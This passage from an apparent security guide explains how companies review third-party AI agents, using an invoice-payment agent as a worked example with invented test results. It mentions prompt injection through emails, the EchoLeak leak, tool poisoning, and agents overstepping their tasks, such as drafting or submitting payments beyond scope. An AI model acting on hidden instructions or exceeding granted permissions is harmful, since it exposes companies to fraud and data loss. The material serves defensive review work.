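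Shorter access token lifetimes are the simplest improvement, and their main drawback is more frequent renewal. But they help only after the company has cancelled the refresh token. Until then, a thief who has that token and the application secret can keep getting new access tokens. The Drift attacker had ten days, so ten-minute access tokens alone might have made little difference. Some sign-in services replace the refresh token after each use and cancel the grant if someone tries an old one, which can expose a thief who is using a copy.

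With continuous access evaluation, a system that has accepted a token still receives updates about relevant changes, such as a cancelled grant or a disabled account. Okta calls the exchange of these events between applications "shared signals". The finance system has to receive the events and act on them, so it may not stop the payments even if the sign-in service supports this feature.

A sender-bound token works only with a cryptographic key that the agent's software holds. In the version Okta describes, called DPoP, the software signs a new proof for each request, and the finance system checks that the proof matches the key identified in the token. Someone who copies only the token can't produce the proof. An intruder could copy both if the vendor stores them together, so the vendor should keep the key in hardware or a service that won't release it. The last row of the table applies only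 to token theft. A misled agent still has its own key, so it could pay out the full $300,000.

These figures exclude the time before anyone acts, which can matter more than the token's lifetime. Airbyte was still contacting customers 18 hours and 41 minutes after the attacker first reached their credentials. If the invoice vendor took that long and a thief made a $10,000 payment every two minutes, the 560 payments would total $5.6 million. The $50,000 daily cap would reduce this to $100,000, because the period spans two calendar days. A draft-only token would limit the thief to reading mail and planting false drafts.

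### Notification and logs

A contract that requires notice "within 24 hours of confirmation" can leave a company uninformed for days. The intruder at Apify was active on 9 and 10 November, and Apify detected this on the 11th. For tokens, the notice period should start when the vendor suspects a theft. An early warning will sometimes be wrong, but having to reconnect an invoice agent is minor compared with the consequences described above. The clause should name tokens, since a vendor might not count them as customer data.

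The company then has to find out what the thief did. Larsen and colleagues found that the Drift attacker deleted query jobs, but this didn't affect the logs. Acquia told customers to check the logs of every service whose credentials they had stored, starting at an exact time on 19 November. The invoice company would need its mail and finance systems to record the time, IP address, application and action for each request. It would also need the vendor's record of genuine requests, because any request that appears only in its own logs is suspect.

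Companies also need to keep logs long enough to investigate thefts they learn about late. Context.ai detected an intruder in March and learned in April that the intruder had probably taken tokens too, so a company that kept logs for only 30 days might have lost the relevant ones. A year is a sensible minimum for a system that can make payments.

### Stored-token questions for the review

| Question | Evidence that would answer it | Answer that should stop approval |
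|---|---|---|
| Where does the vendor keep tokens, and who or what can decrypt them? | A list of the people and programs with that power, and the alert from a test that reads many tokens | One engineer or program can read every customer's tokens without setting off an alert |
| Would a stolen copy of the token work elsewhere? | A test that presents the agent's token from an unapproved address and without its key | It works, and nobody can restrict it |
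| How long do the access token, refresh token and any API keys last? | The settings in each system, and the expiry time of a real access token | A credential that can move money never expires |
| How soon after revocation does each system refuse a request? | The timed test for every connected system, with the possible loss in that time | The company can't revoke access without the vendor, or nobody accepts the possible loss |
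| When must the vendor report a possible token theft, and to whom? | A contract clause with a deadline in hours from first suspicion, and a named contact | The deadline starts only when the vendor confirms the theft, or the clause doesn't cover tokens |
| Could the company trace what a thief did with the token? | Sample logs from the vendor and each connected system, with addresses and retention periods | The vendor won't share its logs, or the finance system can't show which application made a request |
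| Which applications have employees already connected without a review? | A grant inventory from each system, and the current consent settings | Employees can share work mail or files without approval, or nobody can produce the inventory |

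## A worked review of one agent, and when to repeat it

The invoice vendor passes the standard review. Its SOC 2 Type 2 report covers the agent and lists one minor exception, its ISO 27001 certificate names the product, and the vendor has fixed every serious weakness its testers found. At this point, many companies would approve the connection with the credential the vendor requested, a token with all of the clerk's access.

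The table lists the 28 added questions for the vendor in short form. The answers and test results are invented. In the example, the payment tests ran on a copy of the finance system. "Stop" means the answer should block approval, and "change" means the company or the vendor can fix the fault fairly easily. "No answer" means the reply leaves the question open.

| Question | Vendor's answer | Evidence seen | Verdict |
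|---|---|---|---|
| Whose identity do the systems receive? | The clerk's | Finance log names only the clerk, but the vendor's log separates the two | Change |
| Who consented, and for whom? | An administrator | Grant record with approver and date, covering 40 employees | Change |
| May it work while the clerk is away? | Yes, to read new mail overnight | Signed task list and one night's log | Pass |
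| Whose permissions apply if somebody else gives it a task? | It takes tasks only from the clerk | Refusal of a trainee's request | Pass |
| Which other agents can receive its work? | One matching agent | Full list, blocking setting and refusal of a third agent | Pass |
| What keeps onward grants narrow? | "Our agents stay within the task" | Matching agent drafted a payment during a read-only task | Stop |
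| Can the company trace a payment? | Yes | Test draft traced to its email by request number | Pass |
| What can it really do? | A list of scopes | Its token edited a supplier record | Stop |
| Which permissions does it not need? | "We follow least privilege" | A two-page policy | No answer |
| What is the most it could complete? | One $10,000 payment | No cap on the total, so $300,000 an hour | Stop |
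| Do caps survive shared use and retries? | Yes | Repeated invoice refused, but no total cap to test | Change |
| Which permissions are harmful together? | None | It can change bank details and draft payments | Stop |
| Can it approve payments or access? | No, a person does | Its token submitted its own draft | Stop |
| How does it get extra access? | On request, for 30 minutes | Log of a request, approval, expiry and later refusal | Pass |
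| What still holds if an email fools it? | "Multi-layer AI guardrails" | A payment sent directly with its token went through | Stop |
| How often do hidden instructions work? | "We are ISO 42001 certified" | A valid certificate | No answer |
| May the customer test it? | Yes | Contract clause and a test environment with the same settings | Pass |
| How could data leave? | Only in plain-text drafts | Blocked attempts by link, image and web request | Pass |
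| What does the approver see? | Supplier, amount and account, from the finance system | Screen doesn't flag a new bank account | Change |
| What decides that an action needs approval? | The vendor's workflow | The direct payment request skipped it | Stop |
| Do approvers catch false drafts? | Company: usually | They caught seven of eight, and a delivery check would have stopped the other | Pass |
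| Who can decrypt its tokens? | One service and two named engineers | Alert after a test read 500 dummy tokens | Pass |
| Would a stolen token work elsewhere? | No | Mail system refused it, finance system accepted it | Change |
| How long do credentials last? | One hour, or 90 days for refresh tokens | Settings and a real token's expiry time | Pass |
| How soon does revocation work? | "Immediately" | Finance system took 58 minutes, and nobody accepts a $290,000 loss | Stop |
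| When must the vendor report a token theft? | Within 24 hours of confirming it | Draft contract | Stop |
| Could the company trace a thief? | Yes, from a year of logs | Finance log can't show which application made a request | Stop |
| What else have employees connected? | Company: an inventory from each system | An old pilot of this agent, still connected | Change |

### Good, vague and irrelevant answers

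The answer about other agents is good because the reviewer could test it. The vendor named the matching agent, showed the setting that blocks any others, and let the reviewer try to add a third.

"We follow least privilege" is too vague to test, and the policy behind it doesn't mention the invoice agent. The reviewer should ask again for a table that links each permission to a step in the task. If the vendor can't produce one, it probably doesn't know which permissions the agent needs.

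The ISO 42001 certificate is genuine, so a busy reviewer can easily accept it as an answer, but it doesn't show how often a hostile email succeeds. After a second request, the vendor sent test results for both models it uses. Hidden instructions succeeded in 6 of 400 attempts (1.5%), spread over 3 of 20 scenarios. The company can accept that rate for an agent that only drafts payments, but shouldn't for one that can submit them.

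### The decision

The company refuses the connection as requested and approves a narrower one, on these conditions:

- The agent reads one mailbox, through an account that can't open any other.
- In the finance system it has its own account, which can read purchase orders and draft payments, and the matching agent has another that can only read purchase orders.
- Both finance accounts work only from the vendor's known addresses.
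- Each draft carries the clerk's name and a task number, and the approval screen flags new bank accounts.
- The accounts payable manager owns the agent, receives the vendor's notices and can order a shutdown.
- The company can cut off each account without the vendor, and repeats the timed test every quarter.
- The vendor reports a suspected token theft within 24 hours of first suspecting it.
- The approval lapses after 12 months, or earlier if the agent changes in one of the ways described below.

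The administrator also removes the grant for the other 39 employees and the old pilot's access.

The reviewer then repeats the failed tests. The finance system blocks both accounts from editing a supplier record or submitting a payment, and it blocks the matching agent's attempt to draft a payment. After an administrator disables the agent's accounts, the finance system blocks the agent within 20 seconds, but the mail system takes 52 minutes to do so. The owner accepts in writing the risk that a thief could read one mailbox for that long.

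One test that the agent passed also needs repeating, because the agent now works under its own account. It refuses the trainee again, and if it ever failed to refuse, the result would be an unpaid draft.

### Which questions to ask when time is short

Eight of the ten stops came from connecting the agent with the clerk's own access. Trying to edit a supplier record with the agent's token would have revealed this main problem within an hour. If the reviewer had started with token storage, test results and log retention, they could have spent a week getting satisfactory answers without finding the reason the company should refuse the connection.

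The order of the questions also affects how much work remains. Once the agent can only draft payments, the possible loss is much smaller, revocation is less urgent and the vendor's injection results matter less. If the vendor can't work with narrower access, the reviewer can refuse approval and skip the remaining questions.

Some agents don't need all 28. Infosecurity Magazine's *When Agentic AI Becomes Your Riskiest Third Party*, an opinion piece, sorts agents into read-only, suggest-then-act and fully autonomous tiers. Under that scheme, the company received a request for a fully autonomous agent and approved a suggest-then-act one. Read-only agents are riskier than the article suggests. It calls them secure for monitoring, reporting and analysis, but EchoLeak showed that an agent with only read permission can leak confidential files. A better scheme would also sort agents by what they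 read and who can put text in front of them.

| What the agent does | Example | Review |
|---|---|---|
| Reads harmless internal material and changes nothing | Answers staff questions from the expenses policy | Four questions |
| Reads confidential or outside content, or prepares actions for a person | The invoice agent as approved | All 28 |
| Completes payments, changes records or sends messages | The invoice agent as requested | All 28, with a tested shutdown and a way to reverse what can be reversed |

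For the expenses-policy agent, these four would do:

1. What can its credential read and change? The reviewer tries to edit the policy and to open a file outside its folder.
2. How could anything it reads leave the company?
3. Can the company cut it off without the vendor?
4. Who will notice if it gains a new action?

The first three questions are enough for approval. The fourth is included because the agent may not stay read-only. A reviewer with time for only one question should ask the first, because a wrong answer to it puts the agent in a higher tier.

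### How published checklists compare

OpenAI's August 2026 guide ends with seven actions for security chiefs to take first: keep an inventory of agents, rank them by potential impact, set conditions for expanding them, limit their authority to the task, test the safeguards, reassess meaningful changes and plan for intervention. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners provide an appendix of prerequisites that focuses on how to design and build the system.

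The Center for Internet Security, a non-profit known for its general security controls, released guides to agents and MCP in April 2026. It wrote them with two security companies, Astrix and Cequence (*CIS, Astrix, and Cequence Release New AI Security Companion Guides*, 2026), so the guides aren't entirely independent of the market. The comparison below uses the center's two articles on these guides, *Securing Agents and Autonomous Behavior* and *Securing the Integration Protocol*.

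| List | What a buyer can verify | What a buyer mostly has to trust | What the list leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: seven actions | Owners, limits on access, refusals in hostile tests, a practice shutdown | Whether the vendor's logs show everything the agent did | New models as a reason to reassess, token storage, the vendor's duty to report |
| Australian Signals Directorate and partners: prerequisites | Minimum access, expiring credentials, the company's own incident drills | Secure development, isolation and message checks inside the vendor's systems | Human approval and staged expansion, both of which the main guidance covers |
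| Center for Internet Security: two articles | Permitted tools, approval of high-impact actions, comparison of tools with a baseline | Protection of the agent's memory on the vendor's servers | Revocation, the vendor's duty to report |

All three call for limiting access to what the job needs and for some monitoring or record of what the agent does. None covers whether approvers catch false requests or when a vendor must report stolen tokens. The worked review found a stop on vendor reporting, which no setting in the customer's systems could have fixed.

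OpenAI's actions are the easiest for a buyer to use because most of them concern the buyer's own systems. They don't require documents from the vendor, although elsewhere in the guide OpenAI suggests asking third-party services for threat models and past security audits. The prerequisites better suit a company that builds its own agent. One is to use only components whose owner fully understands them and accepts their risks. A customer can hardly claim to fully understand a vendor's language model, but it can require a named person to accept the risk.

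The Five Eyes guidance also advises organisations to consider whether they could simplify or drop a repetitive task, which may be less risky than giving it to an agent. Reviewers should ask this before the other questions. If most of the example company's suppliers could send invoices in a standard electronic format, conventional software could match them with purchase orders, and the agent would need to read only the exceptions.

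Vendors' checklists can fill some gaps if used with care. Okta's *AI Identity Security Compliance Checklist* (2026) recommends a registry of each agent's owner and purpose, and approval on a phone before sensitive actions such as spending more than $1,000. It matches each item to a capability of the kind of platform Okta sells. Its example of replacing credentials every 90 days would have been far too slow against the Drift thief, who needed only ten days. eSecurity Planet's *AI Agent Safety Checklist* (2026), by Sprinto's chief executive, covers whether the vendor tracks model versions, which OpenAI's seven actions omit.

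### What should reopen the review

An approval applies to the agent as it was when tested. Five kinds of change should reopen it, but few of them justify repeating the full review.

| Change | How the company could find out | What to repeat |
|---|---|---|
| A new tool or write action | Automatic comparison with the approved list of tools | Effective permissions, harmful pairs and possible loss |
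| A changed tool description | The same comparison, applied to the text | A reading of the change and a few hidden-instruction tests |
| A new model | Notice from the vendor, or the model's name in the logs | Hidden-instruction results and planted drafts |
| Wider autonomy | Change records for approval rules and limits | Possible loss, approval rules and revocation |
| An agent feature in an approved product | Release notes, administrator settings or notice from the vendor | The four short questions, then the full review if it can act |

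New write actions need review most urgently. OpenAI warns that an update can add a write action to a read-only connector, and recommends blocking the new action until its owner has reviewed it. The Center for Internet Security calls this capability drift and notes that an update to an underlying component could expand privileges unnoticed. The invoice agent's separate account gives some protection. If the vendor adds an "edit supplier" tool, the finance system will still refuse the edit.

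A new tool description can change what an agent does without changing its permissions. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners warn that agents more often choose tools with persuasive descriptions, and want descriptions in a standard, neutral format. Descriptions can also be hostile, and the OWASP GenAI Security Project's *A Practical Guide for Securely Using Third-Party MCP Servers* (2025) lists tool poisoning among the risks of connecting to third-party servers. A reviewer could quickly pass over a spelling correction, but should closely examine a change that tells the agent to use the tool before any other.

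A new model is harder to detect, because the vendor can switch models without changing anything the customer can see. Behaviour shifts with every model update, according to the Center for Internet Security's *Applying the CIS Controls to Real‑World AI Environments*. The contract should require notice of a new model, including a fallback model. When the model changes, the company needn't repeat its tests of the finance system's refusals, which don't depend on the model. Another practical advantage of narrow accounts is therefore that each model change requires less testing.

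The customer may also choose to give the agent more autonomy. After three good months, someone will probably suggest that the invoice agent submit small payments itself. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend expanding access in stages and reducing it again after failures. The evidence for expanding this agent's access should include the drafts that approvers corrected and their reasons, since three months without a theft doesn't show that the agent no longer needs approvers.

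### Agents inside products the company already uses

A review that starts only when somebody asks to connect new software will miss an agent added to software the company already uses. Suppose the example company approved its accounting package in 2023. In 2026 the vendor adds an agent that answers suppliers' emails and corrects their records, and switches it on for every customer. The company signs no new contract, and nobody has to approve a new application. The agent may also use permissions the package has always had, so the grant inventory would not change.

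Roval AI's *Third-party agent due diligence* describes such agents in customer-management, personnel, project and support software. It cites a Gartner forecast that 40% of enterprise applications would have task-specific agents by the end of 2026, up from under 5% in 2025. This is a second-hand forecast, but the direction is plausible, and most companies could check their ten largest applications for them in a day.

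The best way to deal with this is a contract that requires the supplier to announce agent features in advance and leave them off until an administrator enables them. If an existing contract lacks this clause, the product's owner can read the release notes and check the settings page every month. The eSecurity Planet checklist also includes two useful questions: whether the company can disable the AI features immediately and whether it can limit them to particular users.

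Before anyone switches the feature on, the reviewer should recheck why the accounting package has its permissions. Software with fixed behavior may need permission to edit supplier records to carry out a clerk's commands. An agent in the same package could use that permission in response to an email, so the original approval doesn't cover the agent.

### Permissions that depend on current evidence

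A company could also tie an agent's permissions to the evidence behind its approval, so that they shrink automatically when the evidence no longer fits. Shajari proposed this under the name assurance-conditioned continuous authorization. In outline:

```
usable evidence = evidence that is still valid
                  AND applies to the system as it is now

permissions     = what company policy allows on that evidence,
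                  up to a ceiling fixed in advance
```

The most useful part of the proposal is its distinction between valid and applicable evidence. Suppose the vendor tested one model in October and switches to another in December. The October results are still genuine, and therefore valid, but they don't apply to the new model. Under the proposal, software that had a record of the switch would find the permissions that relied on those results and recalculate them. The company's policy might let the invoice agent keep reading purchase orders but not draft payments until new results arrive. The agent can't raise the limit on its own permissions, however well it performs.

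Each change in permissions also increases a version number. An action authorised under an old number must be authorised again, which addresses the problem with the queued trading order described earlier.

Shajari tested a prototype in six scenarios, using 48 automated tests, a set of trading rules and a simulated broker. In one scenario, the trading agent stayed the same while the market moved outside the conditions in which the agent had been evaluated. The agent's limit fell from $10,000 to $1,000 an order, and it could only propose simulated trades for a person to approve. Both restrictions ended when the market returned to normal. Replacing the model also reduced the agent's authority, while changing the dashboard's colour theme had no effect. Another scenario applied two policies to the same evidence. The cautious policy removed live trading, and the other allowed it up to $5,000 an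 order.

Recalculating permissions took about 3.6 microseconds. That figure comes from a separate configuration for security operations and excludes time spent on the model, network, database and any outside service, so it shows only that the calculation itself is fast.

These tests show that the software follows its rules in one setting, but not that a company could write the right rules. Someone has to declare in advance which evidence depends on which conditions, and the prototype doesn't detect any dependencies that are left out. The prototype rejected outdated actions before they reached the simulated broker, but Shajari didn't test whether a real outside system would reject them if permissions changed at the last moment. The tests also didn't cover gradually expanding the agent's authority or reducing it in response to the agent's behaviour.

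The idea is therefore worth trying on a small scale before anyone buys a product based on it. The example company could record the model name from the October tests and have the finance system suspend drafting if the vendor reports a different one. This would work only if the vendor reports the name accurately, which the contract should require.

### Frequent reviews and automatic checks

Repeating the whole review after every change would soon take more time than reviewers have. In a made-up example, a full review takes 24 working hours and the vendor changes something every two weeks. Reviewing every change would take 624 hours a year for a single agent, and a reviewer with 20 agents would have to skip most of the reviews. If automatic checks showed that only six of the 26 changes needed a person, at four hours each, those six reviews and one full annual review would take 48 hours. The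 company would also have to build and maintain the checks, but it could use them for every agent.

The Center for Internet Security recommends recording approved capabilities in a baseline, detecting any difference from it, and refusing new capabilities by default. The default matters most when nobody is monitoring alerts, such as on a weekend. Refusing a new tool may leave the agent without something useful until Monday, but accepting it may give the agent a dangerous capability for the whole weekend.

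Automatic checks have limits too. They can miss a change to a tool's code on somebody else's server if the tool's name and description stay the same. A comparison can detect a new write action, but a person has to decide whether the accounts department needs it. Too many alerts about harmless edits would also teach people to dismiss them, just as too many approval requests do.

Infosecurity Magazine recommends continuously monitoring agents' activity data instead of relying on annual reviews. Monitoring can catch problems sooner, but activity data shows only what an agent has done, so an unused permission to edit 4,000 supplier records would not appear in it. The example company should therefore keep the annual review and add a nightly test that uses the agent's credentials to try to open a second mailbox, edit a dummy supplier record and submit a one-dollar payment to a dummy account. If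 any attempt succeeds, the test should suspend the agent and alert its owner.
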